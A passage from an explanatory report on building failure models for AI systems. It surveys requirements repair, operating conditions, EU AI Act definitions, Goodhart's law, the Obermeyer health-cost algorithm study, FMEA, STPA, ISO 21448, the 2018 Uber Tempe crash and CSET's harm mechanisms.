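| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
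| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The larger detector shows why the objective and the requirement need separate entries. Its accuracy score improved by 17%, but the car still failed. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra computing time, which was only 1.6 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so the delay is probably not the whole explanation.

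They also changed *D* by stating limits on visibility. This repair is the easiest to make and the easiest to abuse, because a developer can make almost any failure disappear by declaring the situation out of bounds. Writing "no dense fog" into the operating conditions protects people only if something stops the car from driving in dense fog. And no car maker can exclude children, because they will cross the road regardless of the stated conditions.

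The evidence for REAL is still thin. Bennaceur and colleagues tested one learned component in a simulator, and the original fog test had only five runs per type of pedestrian. If the repeat test was as small, even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. No real stakeholders took part, so nobody knows how a parents' group and a car maker would settle what counts as acceptable. The researchers grouped the failures largely by hand, did not compare REAL with ordinary requirements work, and have not yet tried it on language models or on requirements such as fairness and privacy. The repairs were retraining and cautious braking, both of which developers could have used without REAL. REAL adds a record of which assumption or requirement each repair was for.

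### Operating conditions

Engineers developed formal statements of operating conditions for self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street in the rain. Khlaaf proposes extending the practice to all AI systems. Each statement would cover the field of application, the people involved, the data and interfaces through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. The people involved include the system's users, those whose data trained the model, and those it produces results about.

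She also wants developers to specify the role of any human in the process, and lists nine possibilities, including correcting the output and carrying the responsibility. The hospital group might write that "a manager approves deletions". This leaves open whether the manager has the time and knowledge to catch a mistake, or is only there to take the blame for it.

General-purpose models are much harder to describe, because their developers sell them for almost any task. Khlaaf argues that such a model has so many applications that no one can assess its risks as a whole. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. The results of *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general AI agents, support her argument, at least for performance. Among four models, GLM-5.2 did best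 in shopping and healthcare, Claude Opus 4.7 in productivity and navigation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in travel and banking. A hospital that chose a model by overall score could miss the one that did best in healthcare.

Assessing each use separately doesn't fully solve the problem. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends agents built on language models for settings where nobody can list all the inputs, operating states and tasks in advance. It therefore restricts them to settings where people can supervise, review and override them. A failure model for such an agent can set similar limits by stating which conditions the designers have tested and what the agent must do in any others, such as stop and ask a person.

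European law also starts from the intended use. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use given in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but both definitions are unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July, which *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces.

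Sales materials count towards a system's intended purpose, so an advertisement can widen that purpose beyond what the engineers had in mind. Anyone writing a failure model should therefore read the sales materials as well as the design documents. "Misuse" in the Act does not require bad intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 that shows the kind of behaviour designers can foresee. Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky, and the driver could have braked but did not. US investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the system and didn't understand its limits, and that the car's monitoring of the steering wheel was a poor way to keep drivers attentive.

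Users can also change a system's purpose. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers from using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider of high-risk AI. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might not notice that it has become a provider. Anyone who deploys a general-purpose model should therefore write their own purpose statement instead of copying the developer's.

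### When a proxy parts from the goal

Many design goals are hard to measure, so designers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. This is risky because of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later stated the law more generally, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target.

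Let *V*(*x*) be how well an option *x* serves the goal, and *P*(*x*) its score on the proxy. Even if *P* and *V* rise and fall together across the options as a whole, the option with the highest *P* need not have the highest *V*. Suppose a clinic has extra nursing care to offer to its sickest patients, and uses last year's costs as a proxy for illness:

| Patient | Chronic illnesses (*V*) | Cost last year (*P*) |
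|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2,000 |
| B | 2 | $5,000 |
| C | 3 | $10,000 |
| D | 4 | $12,000 |
| E | 5 | $8,000 |

The correlation between illness and cost is 0.76, which most people would call strong. But if the clinic has two places and gives them to the patients with the highest costs, it takes C and D and turns away E, the sickest of the five. E's care costs less because E can't get time off work to see a doctor.

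How much a proxy misleads depends on its errors and on how strongly someone optimizes for it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) considers the simple case in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise independent of the goal. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, only a share ρ² of any measured gain is real. With a correlation of 0.8, a team that picks an option scoring 10 points above average should expect a real improvement of only 6.4 points, though it is still better off.

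*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options falls towards zero, and further optimisation is useless. If the errors are even more extreme, the correlation turns negative, and raising the score further makes the real result worse. A failure model should record how many options the system will search through, because a proxy that is good enough for choosing among five suppliers may fail when a program tries a million designs.

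All of this can happen without any intent to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the research on Goodhart's law as finding that the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for widens with optimisation pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser's intent.

The calculation with ρ² also assumes errors fall at random. In practice they may fall on the same people every time, and a high overall correlation can then hide a serious harm.

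### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) documented such a case. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year.

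The researchers obtained a widely used algorithm's inputs, objective and scores for patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with data on the patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

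Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure health needs equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients at a given score also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, among other signs of worse health.

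The cause was the algorithm's objective, which was to predict each patient's total medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to a doctor, discrimination and distrust of the health system. In terms of the formula, *S* was an accurate prediction of costs and *R* was that the patients with the greatest needs get help. Getting from *S* to *R* required an assumption that was missing from *D*, that equally ill patients cost the same.

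The researchers simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which no algorithm can know in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of a better algorithm's results.

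A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data, changing only the label (the quantity that the algorithm learns to predict), and tested them on the remaining third. For each, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
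|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness. All three labels were defensible and all three algorithms performed reasonably well by the usual measures, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

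Doctors' involvement didn't expose it either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Changing only the label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

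The new label, the number of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. It is counted from diagnoses in medical records, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If this affects Black patients more, the true disparity was larger than 26.3% and the corrected algorithm retains some of it. There was some reason to predict cost, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. But to write a purpose statement, the designers would have had to decide whether the programme was for the most expensive patients or the sickest ones. If they chose the sickest, they would have had to explain why predicting total costs would identify them.

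### The objection to designers' intent

This approach starts from what the designers wanted, which some critics consider a mistake. Khlaaf argues that "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values and goals, is only a type of system requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. A system can meet that requirement and still hurt people, and the harm may come from the intention itself.

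Raji and Dobbe add that designers are not always benevolent, and that companies sometimes build a product knowing that it harms people with less power. They reject the assumption, which they find in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 account of accidents, that side effects are unexpected. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a class action over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. They doubt that Netflix would have given in without the legal threat.

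They also argue that the causes of harm often lie outside the design. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A statement of what the car was for would not have revealed this problem.

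A failure model can include the designers' goal without implying that the goal is good, just as a threat model includes an attacker's goal. The critics are right that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe. But without a record of the goal, analysts couldn't tell where the system's objective departs from it or which harms would remain if the system worked perfectly.

This reply holds only if the document is written as a record and not a justification. It should name who holds each goal, since "the finance department wants to cut storage costs" is more informative than "the system reduces costs". It should also support the stated goals with evidence, such as contracts, sales materials and the quantity the system actually optimises, because a company may describe a cost-cutting tool as a way to improve care.

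The list of what must never happen can't come from the designers alone, and it has to apply even when the system achieves everything they want. Raji and Dobbe call for broad deliberation among the people affected, with meaningful ways to dissent. The document should therefore include the objections that the designers overruled and their reasons. If the designers foresaw a harm and accepted it, the document should list it as a known harm rather than a knowledge gap. If the evidence shows that they wanted the harm, the case needs a threat model that treats the designers as the attackers.

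## Finding what the designers do not know

Once the goal and the assumptions are on paper, the author of a failure model can look for knowledge gaps. What the team can do about a gap depends on who, if anyone, has the missing fact. For the hospital group's file-deleting agent, the gaps might include these:

| Kind of gap | Example | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| An open question, which the team knows it has not answered | Can the agent read handwritten letters? | Test it, and keep such letters away from the agent until then |
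| A fact that someone else knows | Doctors need children's scans years after anyone last opened them | Ask the people who use the files |
| A question that nobody has asked | New viewing software no longer updates a file's "last opened" date, so scans in daily use look abandoned | Search systematically, and make mistakes reversible |

A real team could not fill in the bottom row, because a question it can write down is already an open one.

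Some questions go unasked only because the people who would ask them are absent. The hospital group, for instance, had no radiologist. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. One wondered how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". Others said that their teams had blind spots, and that it took time and money to find outsiders with the right knowledge and explain the project to them.

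### Missing knowledge and bad luck

An engineer who knows a hard disk's failure rate still can't say which month it will fail. The usual protection is a second disk. If each disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that month is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the hospitals add a second agent to check the first one's deletions, and both follow the 24-month rule. They will agree on every unopened scan, so the second agent adds no protection. Redundancy protects against random failures, but it protects against missing knowledge only if the backup has the knowledge the first agent lacks.

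Design mistakes are easy to confuse with random failures. Complaints about lost scans would reach the records staff at irregular intervals and from different wards, so the losses would look like bad luck. Khlaaf gives the software example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. This may happen only now and then, but its cause is a mistake in the design. An analyst can ask whether the failure would happen again under the same conditions. If it would, the team is missing a fact that a failure rate won't supply.

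### Going part by part: FMEA

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani and colleagues describe its steps:

1. List everything that a part has to do, or every step of a process.
2. For each function or step, list the ways it can go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Record the effect of each failure mode and its severity.
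4. Record the cause and its likelihood.
5. Record how somebody could detect the failure.
6. Choose actions, starting with the lines that have the highest priority scores.

One line for the hospital group's agent might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | The rule that selects files for deletion |
| Function | Select files that nobody will need |
| Failure mode | Selects a file that somebody will need |
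| Effect | A doctor has no earlier scan to compare with a new one |
| Cause | The rule treats "unopened for 24 months" as "not needed" |
| Detection | None until a doctor asks for the scan, perhaps years later |
| Action | Ask each department how long it needs its files, and delete none of them before it answers |

This line depends on how the analyst worded the function. If the entry had been "select files that nobody has opened for 24 months", the rule would have had no failure mode here, because it does that. The analyst therefore has to take the function from the design goal, not the objective.

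FMEA examines each item in its table thoroughly, but it is weak when harm comes from a combination of parts that each work correctly, or when nobody can identify the parts. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions are hard to separate because the model stores them in a distributed form, without clear boundaries.

### Does FMEA suit AI?

Khlaaf would use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) only to find defects in components, within a broader assessment of the system. FMEA comes from hardware, where engineers know what each component should do, how long it runs on average between failures and how long a repair takes. These figures describe random breakdowns, such as radiation damage to a component. They wouldn't reveal the design mistakes that cause systematic failures in software. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA focuses on components and so leaves out failures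 that emerge from the system as a whole. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Engineers who apply FMEA to AI have responded by changing what goes into the table. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* presents a version called AI-FMEA, which includes causes other than random wear, such as mislabelled training data, changes in the documents that a model searches, and changes to another program's interface. It also lists human and organisational causes, such as automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) and unclear rules about whom to alert. For agents it adds failures in planning and action, and for groups of agents, failures of communication and collective behaviour. Another variant, process FMEA, examines the steps of making a product instead of its parts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*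 (2026) cites an "ML FMEA" from 2025 that applies process FMEA to the development of machine learning systems.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analyse interactions instead of parts. They draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and look for failure modes wherever information passes between them. They ask whether the machine's output is accurate, whether its errors form a pattern, whether it changes when the input barely changes, and how it behaves at the edge of the machine's operating conditions. They also ask whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

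Their example is a fictional airport where an AI system recommends the order in which planes should land. One line reads roughly as follows:

| Interaction | General failure mode | Specific failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| The controller looks at the recommended landing order | The output is not understandable in time | The controller can't make sense of the recommendation |

Analysts then look for the problem's causes and effects. The cause may be unusual traffic at the edge of the operating conditions, or small changes in the data that keep altering the scheduled order. As a result, controllers may learn to ignore the system, or may follow its advice without understanding it. An analyst who examined only the scheduling software could miss both effects.

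These versions answer much of the objection about random failures, because an FMEA table can list a false assumption as a cause just as well as a worn bearing. The line about the 24-month rule does this. The objection still applies to the likelihood column, because the rule deletes an unopened scan every time. The objection about components is harder to answer. Larwood and colleagues cover exchanges between a person and a machine, but a harm that depends on a data team, a model, a manager and a customer would be spread over many rows, which somebody would still have to connect.

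### Starting from the harm: STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works in the other direction, from the harm to its causes. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. They treat safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines have to keep a system out of dangerous states. The analysis has four stages, which the hospital group could complete like this:

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome unacceptable to the people concerned, such as harm to a patient because a record is missing. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. In this example, the hazard is that the archive no longer holds a record that a patient's care depends on. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint on the agent, which must never destroy the only copy of such a record.

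The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The records staff set the rule for the agent, and the agent deletes files from the archive. The archive sends the agent the date each file was last opened, and the agent reports to the staff how much space it has freed. Doctors use the archive, but the diagram has no arrow from them to the records staff.

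**Unsafe control actions.** For every action in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could create a hazard in four ways. For "delete a file" the answers might be:

| Kind of unsafe control action | The hospital group's agent |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | It leaves an outdated allergy list in place, and a doctor relies on it |
| Taking the action | It deletes the only early scan of a child's spine |
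| Wrong time or order | It deletes an original before the copy in a new archive is complete |
| Wrong duration | It goes on deleting after the staff have withdrawn the rule |

The analysts then write loss scenarios, which explain why each of these might happen. The records staff believe that unopened files are unneeded, and the only report they receive is about storage space, so nothing corrects that belief. The remedy is to let doctors object before the agent deletes anything.

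The allergy list doesn't fit the hazard the team started with, so they would add a new hazard, that a doctor works from outdated records. STPA often produces such additions because analysts consider actions that nobody takes as well as those that somebody does. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) splits the four ways into a checklist of six: an action can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. Language models proved effective at working through the list systematically, with practitioners reviewing the results.

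STPA is better than FMEA at finding facts that the analyst doesn't know but someone else does. To write the FMEA line, an analyst had to suspect that somebody might need an unopened file. With STPA, an analyst who has never heard of children's scans can still see from the control diagram that doctors have no say in deletions. But the analysis covers only what is in the diagram. If the team leaves out the viewing software, they won't discover that an update has stopped it from recording when files were last opened.

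### STPA applied to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They divided each case into three areas, such as data collection, model development and use, and drew nine control diagrams. They found that the STPA steps needed few changes for these systems, and turned the steps into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

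In the sepsis case, the team preparing the data could select clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them might do well in tests but give no early warning, because the doctor would already suspect the illness. For the image generators, the analysis found no feedback between the people who assembled the training data and those who built a model on it. A check of the finished model could miss both of these organisational gaps.

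The model itself was harder to analyse. Developers choose its architecture and data but don't control what it learns, which limits how far a control diagram can describe its internals. The researchers also caution that control and feedback poorly describe how people decide things together, that the analysts' own values shape the result, and that a careless analysis can give false assurance. They give evidence that trained analysts can carry out STPA on AI, but they didn't compare its results with another method's, and only four graduate students tried the draft guideline.

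Work since 2025 has turned to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) finds that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. It cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not an AI model, and the claim that the incidents could have been prevented is a judgement made after the fact.

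*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) emphasises that a system may enter a hazardous state even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example of such a state, in which the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. Reversing this hazard gives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. If they don't, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. Many people could have named the hazard without STPA, but the second constraint is more useful because it obliges somebody to keep measuring what the model can do.

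*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors, and an analysis steered by a false description of the system. The work led to 29 principles, each tied to the place in the tool's code that enforces it. The hazards are specific enough for a programmer to fix. They also matter to anyone who uses a language model to write a failure model, since the tool can introduce gaps of its own.

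### Known and unknown scenarios: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without a breakdown, applies to road vehicles. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The same division works for the hospital group's agent:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A duplicate letter, which the agent deletes while the original remains | A transplant patient's file, which doctors have asked the team to keep for life but the rule doesn't yet exempt |
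| **Unknown** | A file with a damaged date, which the agent happens to skip | A child's scan that nobody will open for nine years |

Developers first define what the system should do and under what conditions it will operate. They then look for hazards, for weaknesses in how the system performs its function, and for the conditions that trigger those weaknesses. They change the design or restrict its use, and test the scenarios they know. To find unknown scenarios, they use simulation, varied tests and trials in real conditions, and they keep monitoring the system after release. They aim to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

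A line for the scan would read:

| Weakness | Triggering condition | Dangerous behaviour | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date of last opening is a poor guide to future need | A childhood scan that matters again in adolescence | The agent deletes it | Exempt children's scans | Run the agent on a copy of the archive and let radiologists review its deletions |

The scan moves from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe when somebody mentions it, and to known and safe once the exemption passes the check.

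This procedure gives more weight than the other two to questions that nobody has asked, because it requires a search for them. But the grid doesn't show where to look, and testing reveals a problem only if somebody recognises the result as harmful. An ordinary tester who saw the agent delete an unopened scan would mark the test as passed because the agent had followed its rule, so the check in the table needs radiologists.

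### First impressions from 30 practitioners

The 30 people whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 also gave their views on FMEA and STPA. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes. The interviews therefore record the impressions of people who might have to use the methods, but do not test how well the methods work.

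Most welcomed the structure. They already tried to imagine what could go wrong, but had no common procedure for it. Several found FMEA's sequence of functions, failure modes, effects and causes close to what they already did. They could name failure modes easily but doubted that they could name them all. They also noticed that FMEA doesn't prompt anyone to think about the people around the system. They liked that STPA begins with those people and what they could lose, though one ethicist warned that a control diagram replaces social life with inadequate proxies.

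Participants disagreed more about whether their companies would use the methods than about the methods themselves. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and an assessment can delay a launch. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants expected STPA to need more training and coordination than FMEA, and wanted evidence of its results before using it. One researcher found it very difficult even to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is the second stage of STPA.

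Many also asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Rismani and colleagues agree that this needs more work, and point out that neither method determines whether anyone should build the system. For example, FMEA or STPA might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but wouldn't settle whether a machine should classify people by gender at all.

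### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that Raji and Dobbe discuss killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

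| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; the label is "other", and the software predicts that she will stay where she is |
| 4.2 | 45 | The label changes to "vehicle", again with a prediction of no movement |
| 3.9 | 45 | The label stays the same, and the software predicts travel along the neighbouring lane |
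| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The label changes to "bicycle", with a prediction of no movement |
| 2.5 | 45 | The software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | The label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The label changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for a second |
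| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The pedestrian was on that road at that moment by chance, but the car's response to her followed from its design.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions and either treated her as stationary or assigned her the usual goal of the new category, such as riding along the lane. The sensors had followed her for more than four seconds, but the software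 never combined their measurements into a path across the road.

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software was not designed to brake hard to reduce the impact.

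Removing the suppression, which attracted a lot of attention, would have achieved little on its own. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking had to build up slowly. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. To avoid her altogether, the software would have had to recognise much earlier that she was crossing.

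The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

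That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It removed one after a tablet made note-taking simpler, and could then run more cars. Although Uber rarely checked the camera recordings, it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule over the previous year. NTSB also cites research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the less carefully people watch it.

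With the investigation complete, each gap can be matched with a procedure that might have exposed it. These matches are hindsight:

| Gap | Who had the missing fact | Procedure that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| People cross away from crosswalks | Operators, who met them routinely, and trainers, who prepared operators for them | ISO 21448: list how pedestrians behave on the test routes |
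| A changing label discards the person's path | Engineers knew the rule, but may not have asked what would happen if the label kept changing | FMEA: enter "label changes repeatedly" as a failure mode and follow its effect on path prediction |
| Neither the software nor an inattentive operator brakes in time | Engineers knew about the suppression and counted on the operator | STPA: examine braking that comes too late or not at all |
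| Operators stop watching the road | Researchers on automation, and supervisors if they had watched the recordings | STPA: look for missing feedback from the operator to the supervisor |

Uber later let the software predict pedestrians crossing at any location, kept an object's history when its label changed, ended the suppression and left Volvo's system on. It also put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The result supports treating the failure as systematic, though Uber knew which scene the software had to handle.

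A team working in 2017 would have had a longer table, which might have run to hundreds of lines, and it could have found reasons to rank jaywalking low. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the ten-year crash record for that stretch of road contained no injured pedestrians. Some people at the company knew the most important fact, since operators trained with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. An analysis by the software engineers alone could still have missed it, whichever procedure they followed.

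The analysis would also have needed someone responsible for running it. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

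## Tracing unintended effects to the people harmed

A deleted scan hurts nobody by itself. To describe an unintended effect properly, the author of a failure model has to follow it from the system's behaviour, through the people and institutions around the system, to somebody who comes to harm. For the hospital group's agent, one such chain could be:

| What happens | What could still prevent the harm |
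|---|---|
| The agent deletes a scan of a child's spine, taken at age six | A storage system that refuses permanent deletions |
| At 14 the patient sees a doctor, who finds no earlier scan in the archive | A copy at another hospital or with the parents |
| The doctor can't tell whether the curve in the spine is old or getting worse | A second scan after six months |
| The patient gets a brace too late, or wears one needlessly | Nothing |

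Blocking permanent deletion takes some extra storage and protects every patient, whereas a second scan sets this patient back six months and adds another dose of radiation. But the later safeguards depend less on what caused the loss. The parents' copy helps whether an agent, a clerk or a fire destroyed the original, so it also covers causes nobody thought of.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts something as AI harm only if a clear series of events connects it to the system's behaviour and it would not have happened without that behaviour. If the archive burns down, the loss isn't an AI harm just because the agent was in the building. The test works less well when two causes would each have been enough. If a clerk would have deleted the scan a month later anyway, the patient would have lost it without the agent, so the loss fails the test even though the agent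 deleted the scan.

Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or lost trust. An outsider can verify tangible harm, but reasonable people often disagree about intangible harm. One can lead to the other, as when distress leads to medical bills. They also record harm that could well have occurred but didn't. A failure model should do the same, for example by including a patient whose scan is lost but who never needs it.

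### Three routes to unintended harm

Mia Hoffmann of CSET looked for such chains in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reports of harm and near misses. CSET had already annotated over 200 of these incidents. In her October 2025 study, Hoffmann derived six recurring patterns from them, which she calls harm mechanisms. Three require somebody who intends harm. The unintentional ones are:

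- AI failure: the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- Failure of human oversight: the people who should catch a bad output let it through.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended, but its use in that setting hurts somebody.

Hoffmann also sorted a random sample of 200 incidents, because CSET had not chosen the annotated ones at random and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Most of the sampled incidents were unintentional. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 (45%), more than any other mechanism. In another 48 (24%), somebody had either misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, but it was unclear from the reports which. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts for all six add up to more than 200.

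This exercise showed that the six categories fit newer incidents, but it did not test whether a second reader would sort them the same way. Some cases are hard to place. For example, the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted health costs accurately, so one could call its effect on Black patients either biased output or integration harm.

The 45% figure does not measure the share of all AI harm that comes from AI failures. For a random sample of 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error. The database depends on what journalists report, and they prefer striking events, so Hoffmann expects it to under-represent integration harm. Some harms never become an incident, such as pupils learning less because they rely on AI.

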